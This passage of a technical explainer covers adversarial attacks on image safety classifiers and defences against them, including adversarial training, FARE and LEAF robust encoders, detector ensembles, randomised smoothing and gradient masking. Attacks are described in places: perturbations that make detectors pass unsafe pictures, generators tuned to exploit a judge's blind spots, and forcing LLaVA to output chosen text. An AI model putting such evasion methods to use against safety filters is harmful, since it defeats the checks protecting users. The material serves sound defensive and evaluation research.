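The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the pictures being tested as on those used to measure its error rates. A test like DiSCO's breaks this assumption. Suppose a method replaces all 200 flagged pictures with safe ones. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the replacements, or 10 pictures, so the reported rate falls from 20% to 1%. But the 109 unsafe pictures that the judge missed remain, so the true rate is 10.9%. Putting 1% into the formula gives about −7%, which is impossible.

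Tuning a generator against the judge does more damage. The tuning rewards any picture that the judge passes, whether it is safe or merely of a kind that the judge misses. If the training uses the judge's gradient, the generator receives the same information about the judge's weaknesses that an attacker would use. Suppose the tuned generator's reported rate is 8%. The formula gives a true rate of about 5%, apparently a great success. But if the tuning has mainly taught the generator to make unsafe pictures that the judge overlooks, the judge might now catch only 15% of them. The true rate would then be

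p = (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.30

which is slightly worse than the 27% before tuning.

To correct the figure properly, people have to label a sample of the tuned generator's own pictures and measure the judge's error rates again. People can also check the pictures directly on a fairly large scale. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five annotators checked 2,000 pictures from each of ten methods for nudity and found, as the automatic detectors had, that the researchers' method greatly reduced it.

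## Making classifiers harder to mislead, and checking that it worked

To make a classifier harder to mislead, developers have to change the classifier itself or how it processes images. Extra layers of defense and private weights only make it harder to reach. The method with the best record is adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs perturbed to cause errors.

### Training on the worst change

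Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after the worst change the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The part in brackets is the attacker's problem from Mądry and colleagues. Each round of training has two steps:

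1. **Inner search.** With the weights fixed, the program follows the gradient with respect to the pixels to find a change δ that raises the loss as far as possible.
2. **Outer update.** With δ fixed, the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on x + δ, using the original, correct label.

The update changes the classifier, so earlier perturbations may stop working, and the program has to search again in the next round.

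The thin-evidence example shows how adversarial training changes what a classifier learns. Its 10,000 inputs each differed from a neutral value by 0.005, so an attacker who could move each one by 0.01 reversed nearly every label. Suppose the pictures also have 16 stronger inputs, which each differ from neutral by 0.05 and have the same noise of 0.1. Ordinary training produces a classifier that uses all the inputs and mislabels fewer than one ordinary picture in a million, but nearly every attacked one. Adversarial training gives the weak inputs almost no weight, because the inner search can always reverse them. A classifier that relies on the 16 strong inputs mislabels about 2.3% of ordinary pictures and 5.5% of attacked ones.

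Adversarial training also lowers real networks' accuracy on pictures that haven't been attacked, and a larger training budget lowers it more. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained a network to recognise 100 kinds of object. With a budget of 2/255, it classified 82.9% of all test pictures correctly without an attack and 65.4% under attack. With a budget of 4/255 in both training and testing, the figures were 78.1% and 50.9%.

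Adversarial training also takes more computation than standard training. If the inner search has ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that a robust model may need to be much larger, which further increases the computation relative to standard training.

The protection also depends on the kind of change used in training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training against changes with a limit on how much each pixel's value can change gives limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. They still found adversarial training the strongest of the defences they re-tested on CIFAR-10. Mądry and colleagues' version classified 47% of all test pictures correctly at ε = 0.031.

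### Keeping the embedding in place

Since many safety classifiers use CLIP's image encoder, one robust encoder could protect them all. An early attempt, TeCoA, adversarially trained the encoder to pick the right label from the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. This distorted the embeddings of pictures outside those categories. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method without labels called FARE, for "fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings". Its loss for a picture x is

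L(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

- x is the original picture and z an altered version of it.
- ‖z − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, which may not exceed ε.
- φ is the encoder in training, and φ(z) is the embedding it gives the altered picture.
- φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, whose weights stay fixed.
- ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² is the squared distance between the two embeddings, the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

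If the first two entries were 0.6 and 0.8 in φ₀(x) and 0.9 and 0.4 in φ(z), they would add 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25 to the loss. The inner search looks for the altered picture with the largest distance, and the outer update then adjusts φ to reduce that distance.

The unaltered picture is one of the permitted values of z, so the same loss also keeps the embeddings of ordinary pictures close to their original values. An operator can therefore put the new encoder into an existing system without retraining the rest. The training also doesn't require anyone to collect and label unsafe pictures.

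Schlarmann and colleagues prove that changing an image encoder alters the cosine similarity between a picture and any text by at most twice the distance between the picture's old and new embeddings, divided by the length of the longer embedding. If that length is 10 and the embedding has moved by 0.5, the similarity can change by up to 0.1. A change of that size would rarely matter to a classifier that picks the nearest of several very different categories, but the thresholds in the Stable Diffusion filter all lie between 0.18 and 0.22, so an operator who changed its encoder would probably have to reset them.

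Training took two passes through ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computing needed to train CLIP in the first place. The table gives the average accuracy on 13 collections of pictures that played no part in the fine-tuning:

| Encoder | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
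| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE was about as robust as TeCoA and lost less accuracy on unaltered images, though the loss varied widely between datasets. With the larger training budget, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 96.0% on one set of everyday objects and from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images. An operator with unusual images should therefore test the new encoder on them before using it.

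### Robust encoders and unsafe pictures

Croce and colleagues tested whether FARE's robustness carries over to unsafe pictures. They used the detector that compares each picture with a labelled pool, which here held 500 safe, 500 unsafe and 500 borderline pictures. The attacker again knew only the encoder, and the attack budget of 8/255 was twice the one used in training.

| Encoder | Unsafe judged unsafe: no attack | Under attack | Safe judged safe: no attack | Under attack |
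|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 91.6% | 4.2% | 89.4% | 1.0% |
| CLIP with FARE | 92.2% | 75.0% | 88.6% | 50.6% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 46.6% |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4% | 67.1% | 80.2% | 54.6% |

The attack reduced correct detection of unsafe pictures from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with the FARE encoder. These percentages count all the unsafe test pictures, including those the detector missed before the attack, so they give the overall detection rate that operators need.

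The FARE encoder also barely reduced accuracy on this task when there was no attack. TeCoA reduced it much more, and with a different network design its detector found only 32.2% of unsafe pictures without an attack, compared with 94.8% for FARE. Keeping the original embeddings evidently matters when the pictures to be judged differ from those used in training. FARE also made DINO, an encoder trained on images alone, much more robust.

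An attacker who had the pool could aim at particular pictures in it, so the 75.0% is not a worst case. Of the attacked unsafe pictures, the detector labelled 18.6% safe and 6.4% borderline. An operator could block the borderline pictures too, which would stop 81.4% of the attacked unsafe pictures but also block 11.4% of harmless, unaltered pictures, up from 7.2%.

A robust encoder also helps against pictures that an attacker has prepared using the public version of CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues altered photographs to spoil LLaVA's captions. The caption score of LLaVA with its usual encoder fell from about 115 to 3. LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored 105 on the same altered photographs, about the same as on unaltered ones. An operator who switched to a robust encoder could therefore expect to stop many ready-made attacks, at least until attackers obtained the new encoder.

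### More detections, more false alarms

Croce and colleagues also combined their robust detector with the LAION detector and treated a picture as unsafe if either flagged it. They left out the borderline pictures here, because the LAION detector has only two labels.

| Detector | Unsafe judged unsafe: no attack | Under attack | Safe judged safe: no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION detector | 99.6% | 28.2% | 98.2% | 13.1% |
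| Robust CLIP with labelled pool | 98.4% | 82.8% | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Either one flags | 99.8% | 91.0% | 89.6% | 9.3% |

The combination blocked 91.0% of unsafe pictures, but its accuracy on safe pictures fell to 9.3% under attack, lower than that of either detector alone. Because it blocks a picture when either detector flags it, an attacker has to mislead both detectors to get an unsafe picture passed, but only one to get a safe picture blocked.

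Blocking only the pictures that both detectors flag would stop fewer safe pictures than blocking those that either flags, but it would miss more unsafe ones. The figures in the table imply that both detectors flagged 28.2 + 82.8 − 91.0 = 20.0% of the attacked unsafe pictures, so this rule would let the other 80% through.

The 91.0% figure could be too low, because Croce and colleagues attacked each detector separately and counted a picture as missed if both attacks worked, whereas a real attacker would need a single altered picture that misleads both. It could also be too high, because an attacker who used the LAION detector's public small network could make that detector miss everything, and the combination would then catch only the 82.8% that the robust detector catches by itself.

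The 9.3% applies only to safe pictures that someone has altered in order to get them blocked. For everyone else, the relevant change is from 98.2% to 89.6%. (The two detectors' separate false alarm rates add up to only 9.6%, so the combined rate of 10.4% must contain a small error or come from a different sample.)

Suppose a site receives a million uploads, of which 10,000 are unsafe, and attackers have altered 1,000 of those. The LAION detector alone would miss about 750 unsafe pictures and wrongly flag about 18,000 safe ones. The combination would miss about 110 and wrongly flag about 100,000. For each extra unsafe picture it caught, the combination would wrongly flag roughly 130 more safe ones.

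This trade-off suits a company filtering training data, which loses only some harmless pictures. Croce and colleagues make the same argument for LAION. The trade-off is worse for a service that refuses paying customers' pictures, though the service could send disputed pictures to a slower check instead of blocking them.

### Several classifiers at once

Most of the combination's strength came from the robust detector. DreamSim combines three ordinary encoders, and its detections still collapsed under attack.

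A version of the 10,000-input example shows why adding ordinary classifiers helps so little. In this version, three classifiers have weights of +0.01 or −0.01 that are unrelated to one another. The attacker changes each input in the direction that lowers at least two of the three scores. For any one classifier, that direction lowers the score for about three quarters of the inputs and raises it for the rest, so the score falls by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, instead of the 1.0 that an attack on that classifier alone would achieve. Running three classifiers takes three times the computing but only halves the drop in each score, and the attacker can restore the full drop by doubling the change to each input. Real encoders probably protect one another even less, because networks trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses.

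### Robust text encoders

Classifiers that read the prompt also have a text encoder to protect. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) adapts FARE to CLIP's text encoder. The resulting method, LEAF, trains the encoder to give a slightly misspelled sentence nearly the same embedding as the original. To find misspellings to train on, LEAF tries a limited number of single-character replacements and keeps the one that moves the embedding furthest, because it can't follow a gradient from one letter to another.

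In a test of sorting news articles by topic, where an attacker could change one character of each article, LEAF raised accuracy from the ordinary encoder's 44.5% to 63.3%. Roughly half of the gain came from training on random misspellings, without searching for the most damaging one.

The search must not change the meaning of the text. Replacing one letter turns "cat" into "car", and an encoder trained to treat the two alike would perform worse. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore excluded replacements that create a new English word. Without that rule, CLIP's accuracy at recognising photographs fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. With the rule, it fell only a little.

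Robust text encoders could help prompt checks and joint checks built on CLIP, though news articles are only indirect evidence of how they would handle forbidden prompts. Robust encoders would do little for the Stable Diffusion filter, which reads no text when it judges a picture. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion makes better pictures from misspelled prompts when it has a robust encoder, so an encoder that helps a filter recognise a misspelled forbidden word could also help the generator draw it.

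### Randomised smoothing

All the results so far come from attacks that failed, and a better attack might succeed. Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee instead. The operator makes many copies of the picture, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p the probability that the classifier labels a noisy copy "unsafe". If p is more than one half, the majority label stays "unsafe" for every change to the picture whose total size is less than

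R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has a share p of the curve's area below it. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so noise with σ = 0.25 gives R ≈ 0.58.

No attack can break this guarantee, but it covers much smaller changes than the usual tests do. A 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values, and changing each by 0.01, the budget in UnsafeBench, gives a total change of size √150,528 × 0.01 ≈ 3.9. A radius of 0.58 covers a change of only about 0.0015 to every value, less than half of one step on the scale of 0 to 255. Raising R to 3.9 with the same p would take noise with σ ≈ 1.7, more than the whole distance from black to white, and few classifiers could recognise anything in such a picture.

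The guarantee also covers only the stability of the label, so an unsafe picture wrongly labeled "safe" can get the same guarantee as a correctly labeled one. It doesn't cover larger changes, or cropping or rotation that changes many pixel values a lot. Because the operator can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. A useful estimate can take hundreds or thousands of classifier runs per picture, which is a lot of computation for a service that checks millions of pictures.

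The closest evidence for unsafe pictures comes from LipSim, an image-similarity model that gets its guarantee in a different way, by limiting how fast its embedding can change as the picture changes. In Croce and colleagues' test, the more robust version of LipSim caught 65.8% of unsafe pictures without an attack, far fewer than ordinary CLIP, and 26.2% under attack. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, which allows a total change of about 12 in L2 norm. Against changes that large, the FARE encoder, which has no guarantee, was much harder to mislead than LipSim.

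### Cleaning the picture first

Input purification tries to remove an attacker's changes from a picture before it reaches the classifier. If g is the cleaning step and f is the classifier, the service computes f(g(x)) for each picture x. The cleaning can be a simple operation such as blurring or recompression, which takes little compute, or it can use a generative model to replace the picture with a similar, more typical one.

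Small adversarial changes are often fragile, so cleaning an image before classifying it can work well against an attacker who doesn't know about the cleaning. It can fail when the attacker takes it into account. Athalye and colleagues re-tested several defences that transform the input, using attacks that accounted for each defence. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% for a defence that cleaned each image and for another that randomly resized it. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 9% for a defence that used a generative model.

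These defences had seemed strong because some cleaning steps have no usable gradient, but an attacker can often ignore the cleaning step when computing the gradient. A cleaned picture has to look almost the same as the original, or the classifier would make mistakes on ordinary pictures too, so the gradient computed this way is often close enough to the true one.

Newer purifiers add noise to the picture and then use a diffusion model to remove it, much as a generator does. This takes far more computing than blurring. The defence is also harder to test, because a gradient has to pass through many denoising steps and can become extremely small or extremely large. A high score may therefore mean only that the test failed to produce a usable gradient.

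### Gradient masking

Even simple rounding can cause gradient masking. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.05. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives a gradient-based search no direction. The test might measure a robust accuracy of 100%. But changing a pixel from 0.074 to 0.076 changes its rounded value from 0.05 to 0.10, so rounding turns a change of 0.002 into one of 0.05.

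Athalye and colleagues describe three reasons a classifier's gradient can fail to guide an attack. A step such as rounding can leave the gradient missing or wrong, random noise in the classifier can make the gradient unreliable, and a very long calculation can make it vanish or explode. They examined nine defences presented at a 2018 machine-learning conference as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven depended on one of these effects. Using attacks adapted to each design, the researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

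Several checks can reveal the problem:

- **Larger budgets.** With no limit on the change, an attacker could replace the whole picture with a different one, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. If it levels off above zero, the search is failing.
- **More iterations.** A longer search should find at least as many errors as a short one. Testers should lengthen it until the result stops changing. A repeated-gradient test that finds fewer errors than a one-step test is a bad sign.
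- **A gradient-free test.** Some methods use only the classifier's answers. They have less information, so if they find errors that the gradient-based test missed, the gradients were probably misleading. Large numbers of random changes shouldn't find such errors either.
- **Tests designed around the defence.** The tester asks how this particular design could disrupt a gradient, then builds a test that avoids the problem.

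According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a defence that does very well against white-box attacks but only fairly well against black-box ones probably combines real robustness with gradient masking.

Croce and colleagues ran the first three checks on their robust CLIP encoders. Accuracy fell to zero at large budgets. When they made the search 20 times as long, accuracy stayed at 74.3%, and a gradient-free test found no further errors. This is good evidence that FARE makes the encoder itself more robust. But they ran the checks on a different task: deciding which of two pictures looks more like a third. The 75.0% for unsafe pictures comes from a single attack, so it is less certain.

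Passing such checks does not prove that a classifier is robust. Popovic and colleagues studied a defence that adds random noise inside an adversarially trained network. It showed none of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed, and at a budget of 4/255, one version seemed to raise accuracy under attack from 50.9% to 60.6%. But a test designed for the defence, which averaged the gradient over many samples of the noise, reduced accuracy to 44.5%. The noise had made the network slightly easier to mislead, while making its errors harder for attacks to find. Unlike randomised smoothing, this defence had no guarantee that could have revealed the mistake.

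Testing a defence is harder than attacking it because, as Athalye and colleagues point out, a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while one successful attack is enough to show that the defence fails.

### LLaVA and PerspectiveVision

In UnsafeBench, the repeated-gradient test found more errors than DeepFool in all five conventional classifiers, but far fewer than DeepFool in LLaVA. The 71.2% of LLaVA's answers on real-world pictures that withstood the repeated-gradient test therefore probably overstates its robustness.

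Schlarmann and colleagues got similar results when they attacked the same version of LLaVA on other tasks with a smaller budget, 2/255, or about 0.008. Its accuracy at answering questions about pictures fell from 74.5% to 2.9%. In a second experiment, they tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence they had chosen, such as a false warning about vaccines, and succeeded with all 150 combinations of picture and sentence. An attacker who can do that can presumably also make the model output "safe".

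That attack needed a very long search, and it worked much less often with a twentieth as many steps. Higher numerical precision also made the attack stronger on the question-answering task. A shorter or less precise search would have made the same model look far more robust than it is. When the researchers replaced LLaVA's encoder with the FARE version trained at 4/255, the long search failed every time, even with twice the budget. They didn't have to retrain the language model, so this may be one of the less compute-intensive ways to protect a similarly built guard.

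The same question applies to PerspectiveVision, the fine-tuned version of LLaVA. Qu and colleagues trained it with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. They used no adversarial training, yet its robust accuracy was far higher than LLaVA's. The figures below count only pictures that PerspectiveVision classified correctly before the attack, 500 from each collection.

| Pictures | Random noise | One step | Repeated gradient | DeepFool |
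|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnsafeBench, held back from training | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.926 | 0.936 |
| AI-generated pictures from another collection | 0.966 | 0.912 | 0.886 | 0.884 |

Some of this improvement may be real. Fine-tuning a model for one task can move its scores further from the decision threshold, so an attacker has to shift them more. The repeated-gradient test also found more errors than the one-step test, as it should.

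Other evidence suggests that the test was weak. On the UnsafeBench pictures, random noise changed 1.4% of PerspectiveVision's answers and the repeated-gradient test changed 7.4%, about five times as many. For the conventional classifiers, noise changed at most 0.1% and the repeated-gradient test changed more than 99%. The gradient was therefore probably a poor guide to PerspectiveVision's errors.

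Ordinary fine-tuning also did little for robustness in two other cases. Croce and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune ordinary CLIP on a visual similarity task, and the resulting detector caught 76.2% of unsafe pictures without an attack and 6.5% with one. Llama Guard 3 Vision, another fine-tuned vision-language model, missed most of what it had previously caught when Meta altered the picture in a prompt, though Meta used a larger attack budget than Croce and colleagues did.

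Qu and colleagues tested PerspectiveVision at only one perturbation budget and one limit on search length. They report no gradient-free test and none designed around the fine-tuned model. Their search aimed for the opposite verdict, an approach that had missed many of LLaVA's errors. PerspectiveVision's weights are public, so other researchers can run the missing checks. Until they do, 0.926 is best treated as an upper limit on its robust accuracy for those 500 pictures at ε = 0.01, and the true figure could be much lower.
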